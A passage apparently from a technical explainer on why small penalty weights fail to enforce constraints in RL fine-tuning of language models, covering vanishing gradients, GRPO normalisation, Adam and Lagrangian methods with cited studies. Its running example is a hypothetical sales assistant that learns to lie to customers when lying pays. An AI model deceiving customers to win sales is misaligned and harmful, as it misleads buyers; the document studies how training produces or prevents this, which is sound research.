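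The factor of probability also gives an advantage to whatever the model already does. Suppose that honest and lying pitches both earn 1 before the penalty for lying, that the penalty's weight *w* is 0.1, and that a reply without a pitch earns 0.1. The assistant starts with 94% replies without a pitch, 5% lies and 1% honest pitches. Honest pitches earn the most reward, but the logit for lying at first rises more than four times as fast as the logit for honesty, because lies are five times as common. By the time the replies without a pitch have disappeared, the assistant nearly always lies, and honest pitches are so rare that their logit barely moves. The rewards and starting probabilities come from an abstract example that Mei and colleagues used. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) found that ordinary gradient ascent needs over 7,000 iterations to escape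 this state. If the assistant instead starts with 5% honest pitches and 1% lies, it converges quickly to honesty.

Mei and Osband propose to fix this by scaling down the updates from low-scoring answers, especially rare ones. They prove that when those updates are dropped completely, the bound on the escape time grows only with the logarithm of the initial imbalance. This would help an assistant discover honest pitches, but it seems poorly suited to removing rare lies, because a penalised lie is a low-scoring answer. With one honest and one lying answer, dropping the low-scoring updates removes a 1% rate of lying about a hundred times more slowly than the ordinary gradient does.

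Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. They compare training on the true reward, which causes the delay, with training on an altered reward that gives a mediocre answer the lowest possible score. For the sales assistant, this is a reason to set *w* well above the break-even weight. A small *w* may make honesty the best policy, but training can still stall on lying, which remains a mediocre answer.

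They also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two formatting instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and another gave one point only for following both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one under partial credit but both under the all-or-nothing reward. The two instructions had *equal* weight, so a low coefficient did not cause the failure. In some other runs, however, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

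### Vanishing gradients

An update compares answers, so it needs answers that differ in reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that, for any one prompt,

size of the gradient ≤ 6 × *L* × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)<sup>2/3</sup>

where *L* is the length of the answer and γ measures how strongly the network's logits respond to its parameters. The bound doesn't depend on the average reward, so a model can be far from the best answer and still have almost no gradient.

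The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the bound also applies to the penalty for lying on its own. The penalty's standard deviation is *w* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is close to zero when lies are very rare or nearly universal. If an assistant lies in 999 of 1,000 conversations about a faulty kettle, training has very few honest answers to compare with the lies. In the two-answer example, lowering the rate of lying from 99.9% to 50% takes about 51,000 ordinary updates at *w* = 0.01, as many as lowering it from 50% to 0.1%.

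Razin and colleagues looked for this effect in seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts where the reward was low and hardly varied. On one of these, NarrativeQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when it followed some supervised training on correct answers. Raising the learning rate by factors of 10, 100 and 1,000 gave lower rewards than the default. The standard optimiser, Adam, doesn't solve the problem either, because it rescales the update for a whole batch, so prompts whose rewards vary little still contribute little compared with the others.

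One possible explanation for the slow progress is that the model never produced a good answer to learn from. To test this, researchers built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. Progress was still extremely slow on the low-variation inputs, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward. On NarrativeQA, after supervised training on just 1% of the inputs for 40% of the usual steps, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full supervised training. For a weakly weighted constraint, a few demonstrations of honest behaviour may therefore help more than thousands of extra updates, although the researchers did not train for a constraint.

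In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to graders that are themselves trained models. They prove that even a perfectly accurate grader can make training extremely slow if its scores vary little over the model's answers, and that a less accurate grader with more varied scores can do better. Their experiments, on models with up to 8 billion parameters, support this. A grader that scores every honest answer above an equally persuasive lie could likewise teach honesty very slowly if the gap is a thousandth of a point and the training method doesn't rescale the rewards.

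### Learning one thing at a time

The analysis so far has treated each prompt separately. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that learn several things with shared parameters. It identifies two conditions that together produce long plateaus: improving one skill tends to damage another, and the agent generates its own training data, so that it learns slowly about whatever it does badly.

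Their simplest example has two situations and two actions, with a different correct action in each situation. In a version adapted to the sales assistant, the correct actions are to recommend a sound kettle and to warn about a faulty one. The policy has a separate parameter for each situation and a shared parameter for the general tendency to recommend or warn. If *J* is the probability of acting correctly in a situation, the gradient for that situation is proportional to *J*(1 − *J*), so it is tiny when the assistant almost never acts correctly. In supervised learning the gradient is proportional to 1 − *J* instead, so learning is fastest when performance is worst, and the plateaus disappear.

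Schaul and colleagues weight the two situations equally. Giving the warnings a weight of *w* in their equations shows how a small weight makes the interference worse. The probability of warning, *J*<sub>warn</sub>, falls whenever

*J*<sub>rec</sub>(1 − *J*<sub>rec</sub>) > 2*w* × *J*<sub>warn</sub>(1 − *J*<sub>warn</sub>)

where *J*<sub>rec</sub> is the probability of correctly recommending a sound kettle. Take an assistant that currently warns about half the faulty kettles. With *w* = 1, no value of *J*<sub>rec</sub> makes the warnings decline. With *w* = 0.1, they decline as long as *J*<sub>rec</sub> is between about 5% and 95%. The warnings start to recover only after the assistant has almost perfected its recommendations, when the gradient from recommending fades. By then the assistant may warn so seldom that recovery is very slow. In simulations with eight competing skills, Schaul and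 colleagues found that each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

Language models show a similar effect when they train on easy and hard mathematics problems together. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems, with and without 256 easier ones mixed in. The easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but performance on the hard ones then levelled off below what the model achieved by training on them alone. In a smaller test with one problem of each kind, progress on the hard problem stalled when the easy one was unrelated. Using a closely related easy problem reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning tends to raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the share of problems it can solve at least once in 256 attempts, because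 most of the learning signal comes from problems it already solves well.

Neither study involves a side constraint, so they support the mechanism but not a prediction about honesty. Schaul and colleagues caution that many complex reinforcement learning systems show no plateaus, perhaps because learning one skill can help with another as well as interfere with it. For example, an assistant that learns to describe kettles accurately might get better at both selling them and warning about them.

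### The geometry of the path

Assistant B's reversal also has a geometric explanation. As in the proof by Paternain and colleagues, a policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the fact that the points for all possible policies form a *polytope*, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces and corners. Each corner is a policy that never randomises. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction.

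*Steepest ascent* moves the policy in the direction that raises the training reward fastest. The path starts straight through the interior. When it hits a face, it follows the best available direction along that face, then along the next, until it reaches a corner. If the angle between the training reward and the designer's true reward is under 90 degrees, the first stretch improves both. After the path bends at a face, the true reward may start to fall.

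In a two-dimensional version, the horizontal axis is lies per conversation and the vertical axis is sales. Honest selling is a corner at (0, 0.3) and lying is a corner at (1, 0.5). The developer thinks each lie deserves a penalty of 0.5 but trains with *w* = 0.1, starting from a poor assistant at (0.5, 0.1). At first the path goes almost straight up, with sales rising to 0.39 and lies falling from 0.5 to 0.47 per conversation. It then meets the edge that joins the two corners and follows it to the lying corner, because each extra lie adds 0.2 in sales and the training penalty is only 0.1. Under the developer's penalty of 0.5, the assistant's value rises from −0.15 at the start to 0.16 where the path meets the edge, then falls to 0 at the lying corner.

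Changing *w* rotates the training reward. The angle between the reward and the sales axis is about 27 degrees at *w* = 0.5 and about 6 degrees at *w* = 0.1. The final corner remains honesty as the angle falls from 27 degrees to about 11 degrees, where *w* reaches the break-even weight of 0.2. Below that angle, the final corner jumps to lying. Karwowski and colleagues show the same kind of jump in an environment with two states and two actions.

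To see how often the true reward falls, they generated random pairs of reward functions and mixed each pair in different proportions to get training rewards ranging from close to the true one to far from it. They varied the type and size of the environment (grids, a grid with a cliff, random environments and trees), how strongly the agent discounted the future, how many of the rewards were zero, and how hard the method optimised. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points.

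That percentage doesn't transfer to underweighted constraints, because the reward errors were random mixtures, not a single term with too low a weight. The experiment also computed good policies by *value iteration*, which works out the long-term value of each state, rather than by following a gradient. It repeated this with less and less randomness in the policy. Karwowski and colleagues expect most policy optimisation to roughly follow the path of steepest ascent, but this experiment doesn't test that.

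They also derive a rule for stopping training early. Progress per unit of distance shrinks each time the path of steepest ascent bends, and the rule stops training when progress falls below a threshold set by the largest plausible angle between the two rewards. In their tests, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. A developer who knows that a constraint has too little weight would do better to raise *w*.

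### Delays and permanent failures

If *w* is below the gain from violating the constraint, longer training makes the failure worse, though it may not be visible early on. Assistant B lies in 6% of conversations after 12 updates and in nearly all of them after 100, and a higher learning rate would only get it there sooner. The failure is permanent unless *w* exceeds the gain, which requires a larger *w* or an honest pitch that sells better.

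If *w* exceeds the gain, the failures are only delays, at least in the simplest models. Mei and colleagues' proof of convergence covers both rare lies and the 7,000-iteration trap, and the plateaus in Schaul and colleagues' two-situation example also end with the policy acting correctly in both situations. Raising *w* helps here too, since doubling it roughly halves the time it takes to remove a lie that gains nothing. But in a training run of 1,000 updates, a delay of 50,000 updates is as bad as a permanent failure.

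Delays can also become permanent in real networks, which don't meet the proof's assumptions of exact gradients and a separate logit for every answer. Shang and colleagues show that if the network represents the best answer and a mediocre one in opposing ways, so that raising one lowers the other, training may never reach the best answer. Lu and Jiang's convergence result for combined rewards assumes the policy gives the best answer enough probability from the start.

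Real training also estimates its gradients from a limited number of sampled answers. When Qu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in a standard mathematics dataset, it solved fewer than half of them. Similarly, the sales assistant might never warn the customer about a faulty kettle in any of its sampled answers. Every answer to that prompt then loses the same *w*, so the penalty cancels out when the answers are compared, and raising *w* from 0.1 to 100 has no effect. The developer first has to get some honest answers into the training data, for instance through supervised examples.

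## How normalisation changes the weight a constraint has in training

The updates described so far used the reward as the developer wrote it. Many training methods for language models rescale the rewards before computing the update, so a constraint's weight in an update can be very different from the *w* in the formula.

### GRPO's advantage

The best-known example is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. As *OR Else* (2026) recounts, it first appeared in DeepSeekMath, and DeepSeek-R1 later applied it to reasoning at a larger scale. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and each answer gets the advantage

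(reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

As before, answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Take two groups of eight answers, with 1 point for solving the task and *w* = 0.01 for a violation:

| Group | Answers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight solve the task | 7 compliant | 1 | +0.38 |
| | 1 violating | 0.99 | −2.65 |
| Four solve the task | 3 compliant solvers | 1 | +1.00 |
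| | 1 violating solver | 0.99 | +0.98 |
| | 4 failures | 0 | −1.00 |

In the first group, only the penalty makes the rewards differ. The violator's reward is 0.00875 below the mean, and the standard deviation is 0.0033. Both numbers are proportional to *w*, so *w* cancels when the first is divided by the second, and the violator's advantage is −2.65 whether *w* is 0.0001 or 100. In the second group, almost all the variation in reward comes from solving or failing the task. The violator gets nearly the same advantage as the compliant solvers, so training reinforces the violation. Its advantage would be negative only if *w* exceeded 0.57.

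The constraint therefore acts as a tie-breaker. The gap in advantage between a compliant solver and a violating one is 3.02 in the first group and 0.02 in the second, a 150-fold difference from the same *w*. Ties also become more common as the model improves. If each answer has an independent 50% chance of solving the task, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are tied. The share rises to 43% at a 90% success rate and 92% at a 99% success rate. So a penalty that had almost no effect early in training may become very strong later, even if *w* stays the same.

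This affects how long a small weight takes to work. In the earlier example with one honest answer and one lie that gains nothing, ordinary gradient ascent at *w* = 0.01 needed about 5,400 updates to cut lying from 50% to 1%. With GRPO's division and very large groups, the same reduction takes about 10 updates at any *w*. Groups of eight are slower once lies are rare, because most groups then contain no lie. They still cut lying from 1% to 0.1% in about 170 updates, compared with about 45,000 for ordinary gradient ascent at *w* = 0.01.

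Dividing by the group's standard deviation can even change which policy training favours. Suppose honest pitches succeed 97% of the time and lying ones 99%. With *w* = 0.01, a lie earns 0.98 on average and honesty earns 0.97, so by the break-even rule the best policy lies. But in a group with one lie and seven honest pitches, all eight succeed about 80% of the time, and in those ties the lie's advantage is −2.65. When one honest pitch fails and the lie succeeds, the lie's advantage is about +0.35. Its average advantage is about −2.1, so GRPO would train the model not to tell a lie that seldom affects the sale, even though lying raises the average reward. With the sales assistant's original success rates of 30% and 50%, the lie affects the sale more often, ties are much rarer, and the lie's average advantage is about +0.27, so the penalty would not remove it.

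GRPO also usually keeps the KL penalty outside the reward, so the division leaves that penalty unchanged. In a tied group, a *w* far smaller than the KL penalty's strength can therefore still have a large effect.

### Denominators and variants

Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) used a framework in which the default is 10<sup>−6</sup>. In the tied group above, *w* would have to fall to about 0.000003 before that constant halved the violator's advantage. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the variance also changes the violator's advantage slightly, from −2.65 to −2.47.

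*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that the division makes a question's weight depend on its difficulty, and its variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves the division out. Without it, the violator in the tied group gets −0.00875, and doubling *w* doubles that number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes a drawback: a question with many wrong answers and a few right ones also counts for less. The same would apply to a prompt on which the sales assistant nearly always lies. With the division, a single honest pitch among seven equally successful lies gets +2.65.

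DAPO, another variant, discards groups whose standard deviation is zero, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). The effect on a small penalty depends on which reward the filter uses. Filtering on the combined reward keeps a group with one violation even if all its answers tie on the task, whereas filtering on task success alone discards these groups, where the penalty is strongest.

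Dividing by a small standard deviation also amplifies grading mistakes. If all eight pitches are honest and successful but the grader wrongly flags one, that pitch gets −2.65, just as a real lie would. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise in the reward, the lower bound on the squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, found that training was more stable without the division when rewards were nearly all alike, as on easy datasets.

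Wang's experiments show how much damage a small reward can do. Wang trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with 10 points for success and a small extra reward for correctly predicting what the agent would observe next. With a coefficient of 0.1, the extra reward could add at most 0.1 points over an episode. Early in training, every attempt in a group often failed, so the extra reward became an important source of variation. The agents learned to stay where everything was predictable, and their success rate fell to about zero. Coefficients of 0.01 and 0.03 produced advantages of about the same size and led to the same collapse. Removing only the division by the group's standard deviation raised the success rate to 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the extra reward.

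This was a reward for prediction, not a side constraint. The same agents also had a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, and runs with that penalty but no prediction reward never collapsed, so an amplified penalty isn't always harmful. The sales assistant would be more at risk, because when all eight pitches fail, those without lies get the higher advantage, which could teach it to say nothing about the products.

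### Normalising each reward first

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give a formula for the distortion. If each component of the reward were first put on a common scale by dividing it by its own standard deviation, GRPO's advantage would be a weighted sum of the results, in which the constraint has

effective weight = *w* × (standard deviation of violations) / (standard deviation of combined reward)

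In the two groups above, the effective weight is 1 when all eight answers solve the task and 0.0066 when four do.

Their main theorem covers training algorithms that adjust the weights, as Lagrangian methods do. Raising a constraint's weight increases that constraint's pull on the policy, as intended, but it also changes the denominator that all the components share. This second effect depends on the covariance between the violations and the combined reward. For a single group, it changes only the length of the update. But each group has its own denominator, so raising the penalty for lying can change how much the prompts about kettles count relative to the prompts about toasters, and therefore the overall direction of training.

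Constrained GRPO avoids this problem by normalising the task reward and each type of violation separately within the group before weighting and adding them. With *w* = 0.01, the penalty lowers the single violator's advantage by 0.0265 in both example groups, and doubling *w* doubles the reduction. The weight now has a stable meaning, though not quite its original one, because a violation is penalised more heavily in a group where it is rare. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original objective.

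This remedy can reduce the protection that a weakly weighted constraint provides. In the tied group, it shrinks the violator's disadvantage a hundredfold, from −2.65 to −0.0265. Girgis and colleagues saw something similar in a 10 × 10 gridworld, where an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and is penalised for stepping on lava, which covers a fifth of the tiles. They tried fixed lava weights from 0 to 1. When they combined the rewards before normalising, a weight of 0.01 was enough to bring lava visits close to their minimum. When they normalised first, lava visits declined gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often.

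In another experiment, the algorithm learned the weights itself, with a 1% limit on both lava visits and running low on battery. Combining before normalising drove both violation rates to nearly zero early in training and kept them there. The learned weights were small, but the effective weights were larger and noisier, and at one point the goal and the lava constraint switched order of importance. Normalising before combining let violations rise towards the permitted 1%, and training varied less between runs. A developer who intended the 1% limit would prefer this result, though the distortion from combining first might have been safer for one who chose a small weight carelessly.

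In the driving experiments, the distortion worked against the constraints. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan routes in NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from real driving data. Before reinforcement learning, the model stayed within the drivable area in 78.9% of the real scenes. They then gave that requirement 80% of the total weight. Combining the rewards before normalising lowered compliance to 64.3%, while normalising them first gave 76.5%. A likely reason is that progress along the route varies in almost every group, whereas all the planned routes in a group often stay on the road. In those groups, the differences in reward come from progress, and the division amplifies them.

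Letting the algorithm adjust the weights worked much better, with a target of 99% compliance for each of three driving rules. Girgis and colleagues also tested this on grade-school mathematics problems, treating correctness as a constraint and short answers as the main reward:

| Measure | Combining first | Normalising first |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in the drivable area, real scenes | 88.7% | 92.8% |
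| Staying in the drivable area, synthetic scenes | 78.4% | 83.0% |
| Correct mathematics answers, 1.5B model | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| Correct mathematics answers, 3B model | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| Correct mathematics answers, 7B model | 73.1% | 88.7% |

Normalising first was better throughout, but it missed the 99% target in driving, and the 7B model trained this way fell short of its 95% target for correctness on the test problems. That model's answers were also more than twice as long as those of the 7B model trained by combining first (257 tokens against 120), so part of the gain came from sacrificing less correctness to keep answers short.

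### Equal influence, priorities and conditions

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had already proposed normalising each reward separately. They prove that under GRPO, in the limit of large groups, the correlation between the advantage and a reward that is uncorrelated with the others equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. Under the covariance law, a reward's influence therefore depends on its variability as well as its coefficient. After separate normalisation, each of *K* uncorrelated rewards has a correlation of 1/√*K* with the advantage, so they all have equal influence.

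They tested this on English-to-Chinese translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. After GRPO training, a small Llama model raised its readability score by not writing in Chinese at all in 68.7% of its outputs, up from 14.7% before training. With MO-GRPO the figure was 5.6%. Dropping the division without normalising each reward separately did not help (70.7%). Adding a large explicit penalty for writing in the wrong language lowered GRPO's figure to 1.2%, so a developer who can specify the violation may not need a new algorithm.

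Equal influence doesn't suit a constraint that is meant to have a small weight. Multiplying a reward by any positive number leaves its MO-GRPO advantage unchanged, so a weight *w* written into the penalty has no effect. In the group where four answers solve the task, the successful answer that violates the constraint would get −1.65 and the failed answers −0.62, so lying to make a sale would score worse than making no sale. Ichihara and colleagues recognise that equal weights can be a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style, and suggest applying weights after the normalisation.

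In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) normalise each reward separately before adding them, then normalise the total across the whole batch. They argue that GRPO discards information. In a group of two answers, total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as 0 and 2, although the second pair might reflect success on two objectives instead of one. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with up to 3 points for a correct call and 1 point for the right format. The format was right 76.3% of the time with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. When they kept GRPO but removed its division by the standard deviation, the format was right 0% of the time, so in this case the division helped the model learn from the smaller reward.

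Even after separate normalisation, the reward weights did not control behaviour precisely. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on mathematics with an additional reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a competition test, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Liu and colleagues think this is because keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right, so the model learns brevity first at almost any weight. This suggests that constraints that are easy to obey may still be learned when their weight is reduced.

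The researchers had more success with a *conditional reward*, which gives the point for length only if the answer is also correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight also had a steadier effect under this reward. The condition puts the task ahead of the constraint. To put honesty first, the developer of the sales assistant could reverse it and give the point for a sale only if the conversation contained no lies. An assistant that lied would then get no point for the sale, whatever the value of *w*.

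Other experiments with separate normalisation went badly. In Wang's household tasks, a version of it avoided the collapse but performed worse than ordinary GRPO without the extra reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) logs four attempts with several reward components, none of which beat a simpler baseline, and attributes this to a diluted correctness signal. At least one of those attempts also ran out of memory, so the logs are weak evidence against the method. But dilution is a plausible risk, because each separately normalised component takes up some of the update.

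### Adam's rescaling

A second rescaling happens after the gradient is computed from the advantages. Most of these models are trained with Adam or a similar optimiser, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so a parameter with consistently small gradients can change as fast as one with large gradients.

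In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) analyse how Adam affects loss weights in image-recognition networks that have a shared body and a separate output section, or *head*, for each task. If only one task affects a parameter, multiplying that task's loss by *w* multiplies the average gradient by *w* and the average squared gradient by *w*². Adam divides the first by the square root of the second, so *w* cancels, apart from the effect of a constant of about 10<sup>−8</sup> in the denominator. In a small network with the shared body frozen, they confirmed that rescaling the losses did not change the size of Adam's updates to the heads, whereas the updates under plain gradient descent grew or shrank with the losses.

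The cancellation fails for shared parameters, because the task's gradient dominates both averages. Suppose a parameter receives a steady gradient of 1 from the task and −0.01 from the constraint. The sum is 0.99, and Adam divides it by 0.99, so the parameter moves at full speed in the task's direction. If only the constraint affected the parameter, a gradient of −0.01 would be enough to move the parameter at full speed in the constraint's direction. Elich and colleagues found that giving each task its own Adam optimiser restores the cancellation for all parameters, which would make *w* irrelevant.

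A language model normally has no separate head for honesty. The sales assistant uses largely the same parameters to sell kettles and to describe them truthfully, so Adam probably does little to strengthen a small penalty for lying. Some parameters may be exceptions, such as those that matter mainly in conversations about faulty products, but the task reward usually affects even these somewhat.

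## Methods that enforce a constraint instead of fixing its weight

A weight chosen in advance can turn out far too small, because the gain from violating the constraint changes as the model improves and normalisation changes the effect of a given *w*. With a constrained method, the developer sets a limit and the algorithm works out how large a penalty is needed to meet it.

### The Lagrangian method

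The most common version repeats these steps:

1. Run a batch of conversations and estimate the violation rate.
2. Add α × (violation rate − *d*) to the multiplier λ, where *d* is the limit and α sets the step size, but never let λ fall below zero.
3. Update the policy on task reward − λ × violations.

Suppose lying increases the reward by 0.2 with every customer, the developer allows lies in 10% of conversations, and the assistant starts out lying in half of them. Let λ start at 0 and let α be 0.5. The policy follows the KL-regularised update with a step size of 10, so each round changes the log-odds of lying by 10 × (0.2 − λ).

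| Round | λ | Rate of lying | Rate of lying with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 12% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.04% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.4% | 11% |
| 12 | 0 | 15% | 13% |
| 13 | 0.03 | 51% | 12% |
| 15 | 0.40 | 10% | 9.8% |

By round 3 the assistant is well within the limit, but λ is still twice the break-even weight. λ can fall by at most 0.05 per round, because the rate of lying can't be more than 10 points below the limit, so lying overshoots to 0.04%. Then λ drops below 0.2 and stays there until lying is back at 51%, and the cycle starts again. Smaller steps would slow the cycle but not remove it.

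Over rounds 1 to 13, lying averages 10.2% and λ averages 0.20, both almost exactly right. But a company releases one version of its model, and the version from round 13 lies in half its conversations. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows that in a very simple problem of this kind, updating the policy and the multiplier simultaneously makes them spiral away from the solution, even though theory guarantees that their averages converge.

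The last column of the table shows a run with a KL penalty of strength 0.05 towards a reference model that lies half the time. The penalty damps the swings, and λ (not shown for this run) moves towards about 0.31. Li and colleagues caution that a KL penalty doesn't ensure this in general.

Compliance with a strict limit is also hard to measure. If the limit is 1% and the assistant lies in exactly 1% of conversations, 37% of batches of 100 conversations will contain no lies, so λ will fluctuate by chance unless batches are large or α is small.

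### What reward-constrained policy optimisation guarantees

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) prove in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* that a version of this method (RCPO) converges to a policy that meets the limit. The proof requires the multiplier to change much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy nearly settles before the penalty for a violation changes. It also assumes, roughly, that training only to reduce violations would never get stuck above the limit. The guarantee covers only the final policy, which may not be the best one within the limit.

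RCPO applies a penalty weighted by λ at every step, but adjusts λ using the developer's stated constraint. For instance, it might penalise the sales assistant for each false sentence but adjust λ according to the share of conversations that contain a lie. This gives the policy faster feedback, but it works only if policies that minimise the per-sentence penalty also meet the developer's limit.

Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots, with a limit of 25% on average motor torque. Four of them show how differently one fixed weight can behave:

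| Robot | No penalty: torque, reward | Fixed weight of 0.1: torque, reward | RCPO: torque, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |

A fixed penalty weight of 0.1 failed to bring Swimmer within the limit but stopped HalfCheetah from earning any reward. RCPO, which adapts the weight, ended near the limit on all four tasks. But on Walker2d, which met the limit without any penalty, RCPO lost more than four-fifths of the reward and ended slightly over the limit, so an adaptive weight can do harm when the constraint isn't binding.

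### Controlling each update

The Lagrangian method reacts to violations after they happen. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces CPO, a method that predicts violations before each update. CPO looks for the policy change that most increases the estimated reward while keeping predicted violations within *d* and the KL divergence from the current policy within δ. It calculates a new multiplier for each update, so no outdated value carries over. If no step within δ meets the violation limit, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces violations and ignores reward.

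Achiam and colleagues prove that after each update

expected violations ≤ *d* + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes expected violations in any one state. For single-step tasks, γ is 0 and the extra term vanishes. For long tasks the bound is weak: with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400 × ε. The proof also covers an idealised update, whereas the practical algorithm approximates it from samples.

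In the CPO experiments, robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. CPO kept violations close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected. The Lagrangian method did worst on a four-legged robot called Ant. Before Ant could run, it roughly met the limit, so nothing pushed λ up. At around iteration 350 it learned to run, and violations jumped before λ had risen enough to prevent them. A sales assistant that learns to lie skillfully late in training would cause the same problem. Fixed penalties also did badly on this task. With a weight of 1, the robot committed massive violations, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

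CPO has performed worse in more recent tests. Belouadah and colleagues ran it on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, and it exceeded the limit on at least four, reaching 33.3 on one driving task.

Their own method, CSPO, keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a second penalty that applies only while the policy is over the limit. They scale this penalty by how sensitive the violation rate is to the policy's parameters, because the distance back to the limit is roughly

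excess over the limit / slope of the violation rate

In a simple example, the only parameter is the log-odds of lying and the limit is a 10% rate of lying. At a 50% rate, the slope is 0.25 and the excess is 0.4, so the estimated distance to the limit is 0.4/0.25 = 1.6. This is a useful estimate, since the true distance is 2.2. At a 99% rate, the slope is only 0.01 and the estimate is 90, but the true distance is 6.8. CSPO caps and smooths the scaling, which should limit such errors.

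The extra penalty disappears once the policy meets the limit, so it leaves the solutions of the constrained problem unchanged. At the end of training, CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all nine tasks, while an ordinary Lagrangian method exceeded it on four, mostly by a little. On HalfCheetah, however, one rival earned 43% more reward than CSPO and also stayed within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that CSPO needs accurate estimates of the cost gradient, and that these estimates are noisy when violations are sparse. CSPO could therefore be unreliable when the violations are rare lies.

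### Budgets and strict priorities

These methods all limit an average across episodes, whereas Sauté RL limits each episode by giving the policy a running count of its remaining budget. Suppose the sales assistant may make one misleading statement per conversation. After a second one, a penalty replaces all further reward. If the penalty outweighs any reward that misleading statements can earn, the reward-maximising policy stays within budget in every conversation, though a real network may only approximate that policy. The count also has to continue after release, so the company needs a way to detect misleading statements in live conversations.

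Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use a similar idea for their task with two regions, which no fixed weighting is certain to solve. They give the policy the multipliers as input and keep updating them while it acts. The multiplier for a neglected region rises until the agent goes there, so the cycling that disrupts ordinary training helps here by moving the agent between the regions.

*Lexicographic* methods put objectives in strict order, like the learner that considers reward only after narrowing its options to those with the fewest violations. They guarantee the lowest achievable violation rate at the optimum, though that rate may still be above an acceptable limit. They are also very sensitive to estimation error. If two pitches are equally honest but their estimated rates of lying are 1.00% and 1.01%, a strict ordering picks the first even if the second sells twice as often. The usual remedy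 is to treat small differences as ties, but with a tolerance of half a percentage point, the assistant could lie in five more conversations per thousand for even a tiny increase in sales.

### Resolving conflicts between gradients

Some methods keep the weights fixed and change the direction of each update. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that learn from pairs of answers, one of which is better on a given objective. The same conflict arises there, although this isn't reinforcement learning.

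Consider a network with two parameters. The direction that most improves sales is (1, 0), and the direction that most improves honesty is (−0.2, 1). With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the combined direction is (0.88, 0.10). Following it improves sales at a rate of 0.88. Honesty changes at a rate of −0.2 × 0.88 + 0.10 = −0.076, so it gets worse even though its weight is positive.

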